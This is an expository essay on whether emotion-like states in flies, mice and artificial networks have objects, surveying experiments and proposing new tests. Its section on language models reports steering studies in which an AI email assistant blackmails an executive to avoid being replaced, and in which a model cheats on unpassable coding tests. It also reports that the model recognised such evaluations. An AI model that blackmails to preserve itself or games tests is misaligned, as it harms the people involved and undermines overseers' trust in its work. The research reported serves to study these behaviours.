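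*Visual processing in the fly, from photoreceptors to behavior* reports that neurons supplying the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped structure in the centre of the fly's brain, represent the direction of an object for tens of seconds after it disappears. Flies can approach a vanished stripe only if these neurons can change their connections. In *Coordination through Inhibition*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied two circuits in the ellipsoid body. They think one keeps the remembered direction stable and the other updates it as the fly turns.

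A missile can also hold its last course, so the best evidence comes from moving the fly. Titova, Kau and colleagues (*Displacement experiments provide evidence for path integration in Drosophila*, 2023) first showed that flies may find a rewarding place simply by following pheromones that earlier flies left there. They then gave flies an artificial reward and moved them soon after. The flies headed for the spot they would reach by following a remembered distance and direction, which pheromones at the original site could not explain.

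These experiments show that flies can direct their behaviour at something absent, but they give no evidence that emotion is involved. A fly that walks towards a missing stripe need not be pleased or alarmed, and the flies that returned to a reward may only have wanted more of it. To provide evidence about fear, an experiment would have to remove a threat and show that the memory of it affects frightened flies differently from calm ones.

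### Heat that a fly cannot stop

Work on learned helplessness comes closest to showing that flies appraise control. In 2013 Yang and colleagues adapted the yoked design used with rats to flies in small chambers that could be heated. As Baciadonna and colleagues describe it, one fly could turn off the heat by walking, while its yoked partner received the same heat whatever it did. The yoked flies later walked more slowly, paused more often and were worse at escaping. According to *Drosophila melanogaster as a neurobehavioral model for sex differences in stress response*, the effect on walking was stronger in females.

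As with the rats, the difference must depend on control. But the first fly controlled the heat by walking, and walking is also what the researchers measured afterwards. That fly may have learned to keep walking because it brought relief from heat, without making any general evaluation of its ability to cope. This does not explain why the yoked flies were also less active than flies that had received no heat, but the yoked flies could have learned that walking was useless, or that it was sometimes followed by heat.

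*Inescapable Stress Changes Walking Behavior in Flies* re-examined the effect with electric shocks. Baciadonna and colleagues report that the effects appeared again but depended on the context. Lack of control reduced persistent walking but did not affect courtship or walking in an open field. The effect is much narrower than the one on the helpless rats. A change confined to one kind of walking looks more like something the flies learned about walking than a central state. Baciadonna and colleagues urge similar caution and suggest the term "learned thanatosis", after some animals' habit of playing dead.

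The fly's passivity is limited to one situation, but that doesn't show that its state has an object, because a habit can be just as narrow. The fly experiments also left out the step that made the rat experiments convincing, which was giving an animal control while preventing its brain from detecting that control.

Flies can also enter a broader state. After prolonged vibration, they walk less voluntarily, court less and show less interest in sweet things, though they still move towards light. Antidepressants such as fluoxetine reverse the change. The state resembles depression more than fear, and it does not seem to be about the vibration.

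### An experiment that would settle it

The fly results do not meet any of the wordless tests in full, though they come close to some of them.

| Test | Closest result in flies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between the object and an equal alternative | Aroused males chase whatever suitable target they see | A second, equally attractive target |
| Response to an object out of sight | Flies head for a vanished stripe | Any sign of emotion |
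| Revaluation | None of these experiments | A change in what the threat or target is worth |
| Exposing a decoy | Threatened flies avoid a neutral object | A way for the fly to discover the real source |

The first test would be the most useful, but a shadow is a poor threat to use because it disappears before the fly can avoid it. De la Flor, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Drosophila increase exploration after visually detecting predators*, used a threat that stays in one place, a jumping spider or a mantis caged in the middle of an arena. The flies kept away from both, although their ancestors had lived in laboratories without predators for decades. However, a fly does not need to be in a lasting state to avoid a predator it can see.

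Researchers could adapt the dog's choice test by using two discs with different patterns that suddenly expand, as if rushing at the fly. Both discs expand equally often over several days, but only one expands on the day of the test. Both then appear at opposite ends of an arena, with food in the middle. The fly's walking speed and the time it takes to return to the food would show how agitated it is. The object-specific effect would be any extra distance it keeps from the disc that has just expanded, compared with the other disc.

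The researchers would then silence the neurons that sustain the agitation. The serotonin and tachykinin neurons are good candidates. If the fly still avoids one disc more than the other, the preference comes from memory or from a sensitised eye, not from the state. If the preference disappears, the state is at least necessary for it.

That would not quite be enough, because the state might be amplifying a memory that one disc is more dangerous, as P1 amplifies whatever the male sees. The researchers would therefore agitate the fly again a few minutes later, while such a memory should still be there, by activating the same neurons directly without showing either disc expanding. If the fly again keeps further from the first disc, its agitation only strengthens what it has learned. If it now avoids both discs equally, its stronger avoidance of the first disc was part of the earlier state, and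 it would be hard to deny that the fly had been afraid of that disc.

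## Do rodents' fear and aggression have objects?

Researchers have already switched on lasting states directly in mice, as the last step of the fly experiment would require. They use *optogenetics*, in which a virus makes chosen neurons sensitive to light and light from an optical fibre in the brain then activates them. Much of this work concerns the ventromedial hypothalamus, a small structure near the base of the brain. One part, the VMHvl, helps control attack and mating, and a neighbouring part, the VMHdm, helps control defence. Anderson co-wrote several of these studies, one of which uses the four primitives as its checklist.

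### Attacking a glove

In *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus*, Lin, Boyle and colleagues (2011) made VMHvl neurons on one side of male mice's brains sensitive to light. When a male was alone, the light sometimes made him explore slightly more but otherwise did little. When another mouse was in the cage, he usually attacked it within five seconds. Eleven of 16 males attacked females or castrated males, which male mice otherwise rarely attack.

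Males also attacked targets that could not fight back, including one that was not alive. Six of ten males attacked an anaesthetised mouse that lay still, and all ten attacked it when the experimenters moved it. Two of eight attacked an inflated glove that lay still, and six of eight attacked it when it moved.

The males still preferred some targets to others. Dim light made them attack castrated males more readily than females, and they stopped attacking females sooner when the light went off. The effect also depended on what the male was doing. The light made him attack a female in over 80% of trials before he mounted her, but it often failed to during copulation. This resembles the role of P1 neurons in courting flies, which control how strongly a male responds while vision determines the target. The attack on the glove had a target, but the glove had done nothing to provoke it, and the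 male might have attacked any moving object of about the right size.

It is less clear whether the aggression existed before there was anything to attack. Someone who thinks anger needs an object could say that the solitary male became aggressive only when a mouse or a glove appeared, while Shargel could say that he was aggressive all along but had nothing to attack. An experimenter could test this by switching the light on with only the male in the cage, then switching it off before putting another mouse in. If the male attacked sooner than usual, some aggressive state must have existed without a target.

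### Defence with no predator

Kunwar, Zelikowsky and colleagues (2015), in *Ventromedial hypothalamic neurons control a defensive emotion state*, ran a similar experiment on neurons in the VMHdm. When they switched on the light for ten seconds, mice in their home cages froze within half a second. After about eight seconds of freezing, roughly half of the mice began to run and jump at more than 30 centimetres per second.

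The researchers went through the primitives one by one. Running and jumping required about five times as much light as freezing, which supports scalability. Mice avoided the side of a box where the light came on, which suggests negative valence. The effects also persisted. When the light went off, mice that had been freezing moved faster than usual around the edge of the cage for 40 to 60 seconds. Mice were slow to resume mating, and in the box they kept close to the walls even on the side without light. Kunwar and colleagues believe theirs was the first study to show an emotion state in an animal by these criteria.

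If they are right, a mouse can have an emotion state, in the 2014 sense, with nothing in its cage to fear. The mouse shows more directly than the shaken bees that the primitives do not require an object, because the bees had been through something alarming. The mouse's state seems closest to the panic of Dannie, the woman who woke up terrified of nothing in particular. Kunwar and colleagues mention that electrical stimulation of the same region in people has caused anxiety and panic attacks. Anderson and Adolphs have described plans for a similar comparison, in which they would stimulate the amygdala in mice and in people and ask the people to describe their fear.

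A child can fear a monster that does not exist, so the mouse's fear could have had an object even though no predator was present. The light might have made the mouse act as if a rat were nearby. But a mouse that took a rat to be in one corner should have moved away from that corner, and the researchers describe the bursts of running as "undirected". Freezing has no direction either. The mouse could have represented a predator without representing its location, but nothing it did supports this.

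The state may have acquired an object later. In another experiment, the researchers used strong light whenever a mouse was in the chamber it preferred. After 20 minutes, the mouse avoided that chamber, and about 38% of the effect remained a day later. On Russell's view, the mouse might have attributed its bad feeling to the chamber and so begun to fear it. A simpler explanation is that the mouse had learned where it would feel bad. It could then avoid the chamber without fearing it, just as a person can avoid a restaurant that once made them ill.

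### Fear of rats and fear of mice

A mouse has reason to fear both rats, which prey on mice, and aggressive males of its own species. In 2013 Bianca Silva, Cornelius Gross and colleagues reported that the two fears depend on separate circuits. When they silenced neurons in the VMHdm, mice defended themselves less against a rat, but as much as before against an aggressive mouse or a foot shock. Defence against other mice depended on the VMHvl. *The neural circuits of innate fear* (2016) describes a system of three connected hypothalamic nuclei that responds to predators, but not to hostile members of the same species or to pain.

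*Hypothalamic representation of the imminence of predator threat* (2024) reports that fresh cat saliva, a sign that a cat is close, activates partly different cells from old saliva. *Top-down medial prefrontal cortex-to-hypothalamic paraventricular nucleus circuit regulates social avoidance* (2026) reports that inhibiting a pathway from the front of the brain to another part of the hypothalamus stopped mice from avoiding others after a defeat, but did not affect their fear of a cue for shock.

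The circuits may be less separate than the 2013 study suggested. Kunwar and colleagues killed more than 90% of the relevant VMHdm neurons. The mice lost much of their caution around a rat, and some climbed on its mesh enclosure and tried to poke their noses through. But the mice were also slower to learn that a tone signalled a shock, and less anxious in tests that involved no predator. They escaped from an overhead shadow as well as ever, although a shadow is also a sign of a predator. Kunwar and colleagues suggest that killing the cells had wider effects than silencing them because it disabled more of them. They accept that neighbouring cells may have been damaged, though the ones they counted were intact.

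Even a clean division would show only that the mouse has different states for different kinds of danger. That would be evidence against a single state for all dangers. It could also matter for the formal object, because on Prinz's theory a state whose function is to detect predators would represent something narrower than danger. But a circuit for predators could still make the mouse equally wary of every rat. To show that its fear was about one particular rat, the researchers would have needed a second rat that the mouse, when calm, found just as alarming.

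### A trough for aggression

The best evidence on whether a rodent's state registers *which* animal it faces comes from recordings of the VMHvl. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) analysed the activity of many VMHvl neurons at once in six male mice and found a pattern called a *line attractor*. The neurons' combined activity is like a ball in a long, nearly level trough. A ball pushed up the side quickly rolls back down, but one pushed along the trough stays near its new position and drifts back only slowly.

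In these mice, position along the trough rose as a fight escalated. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.30 when a male sniffed an intruder, 0.66 when he mounted it to assert dominance and 0.82 when he attacked. The activity had a time constant of over 100 seconds. With a time constant of exactly 100 seconds and no further input, about 74% of the activity would remain after half a minute and 37% after 100 seconds. Mice with longer time constants spent more of their time attacking.

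In some trials the researchers removed one male intruder and put in another 30 to 60 seconds later. The second male briefly pushed the activity up the side of the trough, but it soon settled at nearly the same point as before. That level of aggression was left over from the encounter with the first male, as we would expect if the state records how aggressive the mouse is but not towards whom. The result also fits older behavioural studies, reviewed in *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* (2017), in which animals that had just fought attacked a second intruder sooner and more often.

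The activity does differ depending on the other animal. The neurons that form the trough during encounters with males overlap by only about 8% with those that form it during mating with females. Nair and colleagues doubt that the first group simply signals that the intruder is male, because nursing mothers attack intruders of both sexes and a group of their VMHvl cells responds strongly to both.

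The mouse's brain may still have a record of its opponent, since the medial amygdala carries information about which animal is present and sends signals to the VMHvl. The test was also undemanding, because the residents had little reason to treat one male intruder differently from the next. In a better test, researchers would bring back the first intruder together with the second and see which one the resident attacked.

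### Aggression in a spectator

The 2023 study only observed these neurons, so the trough could have been a by-product of signals from elsewhere. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. Their microscope required holding the mouse's head still, which made fighting impossible, so they let the mouse watch two others fight. The same trough appeared, and in mice that both fought and watched, about 70% of the neurons involved were the same for both activities.

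After removing the fighters, the researchers used light to reactivate five of these neurons in two-second pulses, with 20 seconds between them. Activity rose with each of the first three pulses and did not fall back to its starting level in between. When they activated neurons that did not contribute to the trough's long direction, activity soon returned to its starting level.

These results answer part of the question that the glove experiment left open, by showing that the pattern of activity that accompanies fighting can arise and last with no opponent present. It is less clear whether the mouse was in an aggressive state, because the light produced no obvious change in its behaviour and it could not have attacked anyway. If it was, the target of its aggression is unclear too, because it had been watching an aggressive male attack a submissive one and might have sided with either or neither.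 It might also still have been thinking about the fight, though the experimenters chose the neurons for how strongly they contributed to the trough, not for any link with a particular mouse.

### An empty chamber

Krzywkowski, Penna and Gross (2020) come closer to testing fear of something absent in *Dynamic encoding of social threat and spatial context in the hypothalamus*. They shut mice in a chamber with an aggressive male, who attacked them, and then opened the door to a corridor back to their home chamber. The defeated mice escaped but kept creeping back towards the aggressor with their bodies stretched out, then turning and fleeing. About half of the VMHvl neurons in this part of the study became more active as the mice crept forward, in some cases well before they got close.

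The next day, the researchers let the mice back into the apparatus without the aggressor. In the empty chamber, 27% of the neurons were more active, and about two thirds of those they could compare had also been more active during the defeat. Hardly any neurons had responded to the chamber before the defeat. The mice may have been afraid of the absent male, or the chamber itself may have become frightening, like the squeaky cupboard door. The researchers could have tested which explanation was right by letting the mice watch the aggressor move to a different chamber, as in the test with the dog and the vacuum cleaner.

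Other results from the same study make it unlikely that the neurons represent that particular male. About a third of the neurons that responded to his attacks also responded when the mouse sniffed a subordinate male in its own home. Krzywkowski and colleagues think these neurons signal social threat in general. Activating VMHvl neurons with light made only previously defeated mice avoid another mouse. Whether a mouse approaches or avoids another therefore seems to depend on what it has learned as well as on how active these neurons are.

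Mice can also want to fight when no opponent is present. Male mice learn to poke their noses into a port that brings them a weaker male to attack, and VMHvl neurons become active as they poke. Silencing the VMHvl reduces poking for a fight but not for water. This aggression is aimed at something out of sight, but any weak male would presumably do, so it looks much like hunger, which Matthen describes as a desire to perform an action rather than an attitude to a particular thing.

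### Making a remembered shock worse

The best rodent evidence of a represented object comes from a 1974 experiment by the psychologist Robert Rescorla. He taught rats to fear a cue by following it with a fairly weak shock, and measured their fear by how much they interrupted their lever pressing for food. Later he gave some of them stronger shocks without the cue. When he presented the cue again on its own, these rats feared it more than before, although they had never experienced it together with a strong shock.

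Suppose the cue makes a rat 80% confident that a shock is coming, and the weak shock has a badness of 1. If fear is confidence multiplied by badness, the rat's fear is 0.8. The rat then learns from the strong shocks that shocks can have a badness of 3. The next time it hears the cue, its fear should be 2.4, even though it has learned nothing new about the cue. If training had only linked the cue to a fearful reaction of strength 0.8, the strong shocks would not have changed that link, and the reaction would still be 0.8.

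Rescorla had found the reverse effect a year earlier. Rats that had learned to fear a signal for a loud noise feared the signal less once they had grown used to the noise. The two results suggest that the fear depends on what the rat expects to follow the cue and how bad that outcome now is. Adolphs's 2026 list equates an emotion's object with its cause, and the results count against this. The cue causes the fear, but the rat seems to be afraid of the shock, which has not happened yet.

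Strong shocks might also make rats more fearful in general, or afraid of the box where they were shocked. As with the dog's rattling latch, the most informative comparison is therefore with a second cue that signals a different unpleasant event, such as a noise.

Rats can also come to fear something indirectly. The Transmitter's *Why emotion research is stuck—and how to move it forward* describes a task called sensory preconditioning. Rodents first learn that two neutral stimuli go together, and then that one of them signals something unpleasant. Afterwards they also treat the other as a threat, although nothing bad has ever followed it. The essay, by a researcher whose laboratory did some of this work, attributes this to an internal model in the medial prefrontal cortex that connects both stimuli with the unpleasant event. During the second stage, the stimulus paired with the unpleasant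 event may instead have reminded the animals of the other, which then acquired its own direct link to the event.

Revaluation shows that something in the process that produces the rat's fear has an object. Shargel could accept this and say that the *expectation* is about the shock, while the fear that follows is about nothing. The object is also a kind of event rather than a particular thing, since the strong shocks that changed the rat's fear were not the ones it had received with the cue. In de Sousa's terms, the fear might have no target but still have a propositional object, that a shock is coming, which is more than any of the hypothalamic experiments showed.

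### Fear for cues, anxiety for everything else

Neuroscientists have their own version of the distinction between emotions and moods. They often use "fear" for a brief response to a specific and imminent threat, such as a tone that signals a shock, and "anxiety" for a longer response to a diffuse, distant or uncertain threat. For some time, many of them attributed fear to the central nucleus of the amygdala and anxiety to a neighbouring region, the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis. If this were right, a researcher might be able to tell whether an animal's state had an object by checking which region was active.

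Alexander Shackman and Andrew Fox challenged this division in 2016, arguing from research on rodents, monkeys and humans that both regions take part in responses to both kinds of threat. In their later brain-imaging study with colleagues, people waited for unpleasant events with predictable or unpredictable timing, and both conditions activated overlapping circuits. The VMHdm also seems to be involved in responses to both kinds of threat. When Kunwar and colleagues killed VMHdm neurons in mice, the mice became less wary of a live rat and spent more time in the exposed parts of three standard anxiety tests. Each group in those tests had only five to seven mice, and all the mice had received inescapable shocks three days earlier to raise their anxiety.

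Because the two states share these regions, activity there cannot show that an animal is afraid *of* something. The states may still be different, since one set of neurons can produce different patterns of activity.

The laboratory distinction also doesn't match the philosophical one well. A person who knows that a shock will come at some unpredictable moment is anxious about the shock, so the anxiety has an object. A mouse in a standard anxiety test avoids the open arms of a raised maze, which are as definite a thing as a tone. Conversely, the mouse that froze when the light came on faced no specific threat, yet most laboratories would call its response fear. The laboratory terms are closer to Price's distinction between panic and apprehension. They mostly reflect how near and how certain the danger is, and a state can have an object whether the danger is near and certain or distant and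 uncertain.

### Puffs of air in mice and people

In *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience* (2025), Isaac Kauvar, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues looked for features of lasting emotional responses that are shared across species. They gave mice and human volunteers brief puffs of air to the eye, which are unpleasant but safe, can be timed exactly, and make both species close their eyes. The researchers expected a puff to produce a fast reflex followed by a slower emotional response, and hoped to separate the two in the brain.

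In both species, recordings from electrodes inside the brain showed a fast, widespread signal followed by a slower, persistent pattern. A low dose of the anaesthetic ketamine reduced the slow pattern and the emotional response but not the fast signal. This is good evidence for persistence, and for a difference between an emotional response and a reflex.

The experiment is weak evidence about directedness, because the puff was the only unpleasant thing that happened. A mouse that keeps its eyes partly closed between puffs may be expecting another puff, or it may be generally upset. Testing this would require adding a second mild annoyance, such as a tap on the paw, and seeing whether a run of puffs made the animal guard its eyes more than its paw. Ketamine could be useful in the choice test, which requires a way to reduce an animal's fear without affecting what it perceives. The drug seems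 to do roughly that, provided that it does not also disrupt the animal's memory of which thing was unpleasant.

### Two equal opponents

Of the four wordless tests, rodents do best on revaluation, which none of the fly experiments examined. The defeated mice do about as well on the test with an object out of sight as the flies that walk towards a vanished stripe, and they show better signs of emotion. But nobody moved the aggressor to check whether the mice were simply afraid of the chamber. The decoy test does not really apply to the stimulated mice, because a light inside the brain caused their state, and no mouse could discover that and redirect its attack from the glove.

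None of these experiments included the choice test, which would show whether the emotion has a particular object. A male mouse could meet two strangers of the same strain equally often over several days, always through a mesh so that neither he nor the stranger wins. On the test day, he would fight only one of them. The experimenters would then put both strangers behind mesh at opposite ends of a corridor and measure how much longer he spent threatening the one he had just fought than the other.

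Mice suit this test better than flies because the researchers could measure the intensity of the male's aggression from the trough in his VMHvl. Once the aggression had faded, they could use light to restore it to the same level without another fight and, as with the fly, see whether he still singled out his recent opponent. If he did not, his earlier preference would be good evidence of anger at a particular mouse.

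## Do trained networks have emotion-like states directed at objects?

The test with two equal opponents requires experimenters to restore a mouse's aggression to a set level without another fight. This is much easier in an artificial neural network, because researchers can read every unit, raise or lower a pattern of activity by a chosen amount, and rerun the same situation as often as they like. It is harder to establish that the network has an emotion-like state at all, although programmers have built such states into some artificial agents.

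### Objects by design

In *What is an Emotion in the Belief-Desire Theory of Emotion?*, Reisenzein (2012) defines emotions by what a person believes and wants. Each emotion concerns a proposition, a possible state of affairs such as a certain candidate having won an election.

| Emotion | Desire | Earlier belief | Present belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy that p | p | | p |
| Unhappy that p | not-p | | p |
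| Hopes that p | p | | Uncertain about p |
| Fears that p | not-p | | Uncertain about p |
| Surprised that p | | not-p | p |
| Disappointed that not-p | p | p | not-p |
| Relieved that not-p | not-p | p | not-p |

In the computational version of the theory, two mechanisms compare each new belief with the person's existing desires and beliefs. When they detect a match or a mismatch, they produce a signal that the person feels as pleasure, displeasure or surprise. The strength of a fear depends on how likely the event seems and how much the person dislikes it.

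Suppose, for simplicity, that fear is probability multiplied by dislike. Mary thinks there is a 30% chance that she will miss her connecting flight, and her dislike of missing it is 10, so her fear is 3. When the captain announces a delay, the chance rises to 80% and her fear to 8. She also hopes, with a strength of 2, that her sister will meet her at the airport. If the airline now offers a free night in a good hotel, her dislike of missing the flight might fall to 2. Her fear would then drop to 1.6, while her hope about her sister would stay at 2. A program that worked like this would pass the revaluation test easily, because it would store each emotion with the proposition it concerns.

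The computer scientists Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch built a working program of this sort, EMA, which they named after Lazarus's book *Emotion and Adaptation*. It keeps a record of what an agent believes, wants and plans, and appraises each item for desirability, likelihood, responsibility and control. The agent can therefore fear one event while it is angry about another. EMA also combines the results into an overall mood. If Mary's fear about the flight had a strength of 8 and her fear about her luggage had a strength of 1, simple addition would give a general fearfulness of 9, with no record of what she feared. This design fits Lormand's view that emotions have objects and moods do not.

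Reisenzein doubts that his theory gives emotions objects. He thinks the signal from the comparison has no content, and that Mary's pleasure only seems to her to be about p because the signal comes with a shift of attention to p. He also objects to the idea that the belief and the desire are parts of the emotion and supply its object, because they would supply the wrong one. If Oscar is sad that he was not invited to a party, he believes that he was not invited but desires to be invited, so an emotion made of both would be about two contradictory things.

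A designer could avoid the contradiction by taking the object from the newest belief, where Reisenzein agrees people ordinarily locate it. The program would run the same way whether or not the stored proposition was called part of the emotion. The disagreement over what to call it is much the same as the one about Susan, whose anger at Janet came with a record of who had caused it.

### Joy as a prediction error

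Other artificial agents have states that people call emotions but that have no place for an object. A *reinforcement learning* agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Joost Broekens and other computer scientists have proposed that joy in such an agent is a positive prediction error, which means that things have just turned out better than the agent expected:

prediction error = reward + γ × value of the new situation − value of the old situation

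Here γ is a number, usually just below 1, that discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent is in a corridor it values at 2. It turns a corner, finds food worth 1 and enters a corridor it values at 5. The error is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 3.5, so the agent is joyful. If it had found food worth 5.5 in a dead end with no value, the error would have been 5.5 + 0 − 2, which is also 3.5. The error therefore does not distinguish joy about food from joy about a promising corridor.

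The agent does, however, use the error to change only the value of the corridor it has just left, for example raising it by a tenth of the error, from 2 to 2.35. So even this very simple joy has an object-specific effect of a kind. Shargel could fairly answer that the agent's record of where it has been determines which corridor's value changes, and that the joy affects only the size of the change.

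Adding appraisals to such an agent does not direct its states at objects. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes agents with six appraisals, each a number between 0 and 1 that the agent computes from quantities it already has. Certainty, for instance, is high when the agent strongly favours one action over the others. Another appraisal measures coping potential, and the designers make an agent "anxious" by penalising it when its coping potential is low. A coping potential of 0.2 means that the agent has little control, but does not indicate what it has little control over. These agents appraise their situation, at least in a thin sense, but their states are not about any part of it.

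### Emotion directions inside Claude

A large language model is a network trained on a huge amount of text to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Further training turns it into an assistant, but nobody programs emotions into it. At each layer, the network represents every token as a long list of numbers. Researchers look for *directions*, patterns in these numbers that correspond to a concept, and test them by *steering*, which means adding more of the pattern while the network runs.

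In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for patterns of activity linked to emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of the leading models. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, in which a character felt the emotion but the text never named it. For each emotion, they averaged the network's activity over its stories, starting at the fiftieth token, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then removed patterns that were also prominent in emotionally neutral dialogues.

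The resulting directions respond to what a situation means as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user said he felt great after taking Tylenol and wanted more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" direction became more active in the later layers, although the user was still cheerful. When a user mentioned an attached contract but had attached nothing, "surprised" rose sharply as the model detected that the file was missing. Reisenzein's theory would predict surprise at this point, where a new belief contradicts an old one. During a long programming job, "desperate" rose when the model noted that it had used up much of its token budget, which looks like an appraisal of poor coping potential.

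The activity of these directions mostly tracks whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words and does not amount to a lasting state, though earlier context can affect it for a while. If a user says that his marriage has been going badly and then describes an anniversary party, "happy" is less active during the description than if he had said the marriage was going well. The researchers also trained a classifier to detect a speaker's underlying emotion even when the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. It chose correctly among 15 emotions in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% by chance. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

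Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a language model may not need to keep an emotional state active, because a mechanism called *attention* lets it use information from any earlier token. The model could therefore retrieve an emotion when it becomes relevant again.

The network also represents the present speaker's emotions separately from the other party's, using nearly unrelated directions for the same emotion. These directions aren't specific to the assistant, since the researchers found much the same ones when they replaced the human and the assistant with two characters called Person 1 and Person 2. The results therefore show that the network distinguishes the present speaker from the other party, but they don't show that it distinguishes itself from everyone else.

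### What steering changes

If these directions only recorded the emotional tone of a text, steering with them should alter the tone and little else. Sofroniew and colleagues found much larger effects. In one scenario, the model plays an email assistant called Alex, who learns that the company is about to replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed Kyle in 22% of runs. Adding a little of the "desperate" direction raised this to 72%, and subtracting the same amount, or adding "calm", lowered it to zero. (The finished version recognised such tests too often to be useful here.)

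On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they added it. In one of these tasks, the steered model cheated every time, and its text showed no clear sign of desperation. So one internal change shifted several kinds of behaviour, which is roughly what Anderson and Adolphs's acid test requires of a central state.

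Steering the model slightly towards anger made blackmail more common, but steering it strongly made its tone so furious that it told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in another steering experiment, pushing towards joy left the text fluent but pushing towards anger produced garbled profanity. A test of what anger is about would need mild steering, because random swearing cannot show whom the anger is directed at.

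### Changing an appraisal

An appraisal theorist would want to change the evaluation and see whether the emotion changes too. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), using 6,800 descriptions of emotional events. The writers of the descriptions had also named their emotion and rated the event on 23 appraisals, including how pleasant it was and how far somebody else was responsible for it. The researchers found directions for these appraisals inside a small model, Llama 3.2 1B.

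Because appraisals overlap, the researchers kept only the part of each direction that the others could not account for. If the network used just two numbers per token, and the directions for another person's responsibility and for pleasantness were (3, 4) and (1, 0), removing the overlap from the first would leave (0, 4). Adding (0, 4) to a token's numbers would make the event register more strongly as someone else's doing, but no more or less pleasant.

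When Tak and colleagues raised the model's representation of others' responsibility in a middle layer, the model more often labelled the writer's emotion as anger, and when they lowered it, the model more often chose guilt. Raising pleasantness made it choose joy and pride more often. The same changes did not produce sensible results in early layers and had no effect in late ones. These findings fit appraisal theory well, and they come from direct manipulation, which studies of human ratings usually lack. The researchers still warn that the appraisals might only be correlated with the emotions, or that the emotions might cause the appraisals.

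Another reason for caution is that the model's task was to name a stranger's emotion. It may have learned from human writing that the word "anger" goes with blame, as people filling in questionnaires may have. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) gives this worry some support, finding that models tend to link anger with unfairness whatever the context. *CAREBench* (2026) changed the appraisals in the input and compared the models' revised emotion ratings with people's. Ratings from the Claude, GPT and Qwen models tested mostly shifted in the same direction as people's, especially when the change concerned whether an event mattered or helped someone's goals. Some other models predicted negative emotions reasonably well but responded much less to the changes, so a correct label is poor evidence of an underlying appraisal.

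None of this shows that a model's appraisals concern a particular object. The direction in Llama encodes that somebody else was responsible, but the experiment doesn't show that it encodes who that was.

### Whose anger, and at whom?

There is fairly good evidence that Claude connects each emotion with the right person when it reads about several people. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 short texts in which two people had different emotions. When a later sentence mentioned one of them again, even by a pronoun such as "her", the representation of that person's emotion became active in the later layers, while the representation of the other person's emotion stayed low. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026) collects harder cases for testing models, in which a single event leads to different emotions in different people. For instance, one roommate opens a window to enjoy the breeze, which blows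 the other's papers off the desk.

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the connection is looser when researchers impose the emotion. The researchers used models that take images as well as text, and added an emotion direction only at the tokens for a photograph of a face. They asked one of the models, Qwen3-VL, about the emotion of the person in the photograph, of the assistant, or of somebody who was not in the photograph. On one set of faces, the log-probability of the added emotion rose by 2.63 for the person shown, 1.78 for the assistant and 1.91 for the absent person. If we subtract as we did for the dog and the two machines, the effect specific to the person shown is 2.63 − 1.91 = 0.72, so nearly three quarters of the effect also appeared for the absent person. The comparison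 is rough, because only one of the three had a visible face.

These results are about who has an emotion, not whom or what it is directed at. A model could accurately represent that the roommate with the scattered papers is annoyed without representing whether she is annoyed with her friend or with the wind.

The closest thing to an object-specific effect comes from an experiment on preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and scored each activity on the Elo scale used in chess. They then steered the model only at the tokens that named half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual scale, an activity that had been level with an unsteered one would win about 77% of the time after "blissful" and about 15%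 after "hostile". The steering changed the model's preferences for the steered activities in particular, rather than making every activity seem better or worse.

The effect is specific to one object, but the researchers chose that object. The result shows that Claude can use an emotion attached to one item among several, but not whether Claude attaches emotions to items this way on its own.

When researchers do not choose an object, the known effects are mostly type-wide. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues steered the model Qwen3 towards anger and gave it legal cases to judge. It recommended harsher punishments, as angry people do, although the defendants had done nothing to cause the anger. But when the researchers injected the anger direction, Qwen3 also became more generous to welfare recipients, whereas angry people become less generous. The researchers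 suspect that their direction mixes anger at a person with moral outrage. If so, it may not be suitable for finding anger with a target.

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found a similar spread without modifying the network. Across seven models, a positive emotional context raised ratings of how acceptable actions were and a negative one lowered them, by more than a point in the largest cases. Human annotators' ratings did not shift systematically in this way.

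### The offender and the bystander

A direct test would amplify anger and compare how a model treats someone who has wronged it with how it treats someone who has not. Nobody appears to have published one. The blackmail experiment comes close, since the angriest runs were vicious about Kyle, but he was the obvious target and the scenario included no equally threatening colleague for comparison. Steering with anger also made Claude harsher in ordinary conversations, including ones with users who had only told it something implausible.

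Comparing an offender with a bystander would also be easy to misread, because anger that merely multiplied the model's responses, as arousal does in a male fly, would widen the gap between its responses to the two. Comparing two equal offenders would be better.

Suppose a network has to decide how much to deduct from the fees of two contractors, who have each deleted the same amount of its work and admitted it in separate messages. Researchers would remove the anger direction from the network's activity while it read one of the messages, but not the other. Later, with no steering, they would ask it to set the deductions. If it deducted more from the contractor whose message it had read with the anger direction intact, and the difference reversed when they removed the direction during the other message instead, then anger that the network had produced itself would be affecting its treatment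 of one person. They would also need to check that the network still described the two offences as equally serious, because removing the direction might also have removed its knowledge of what one contractor did.

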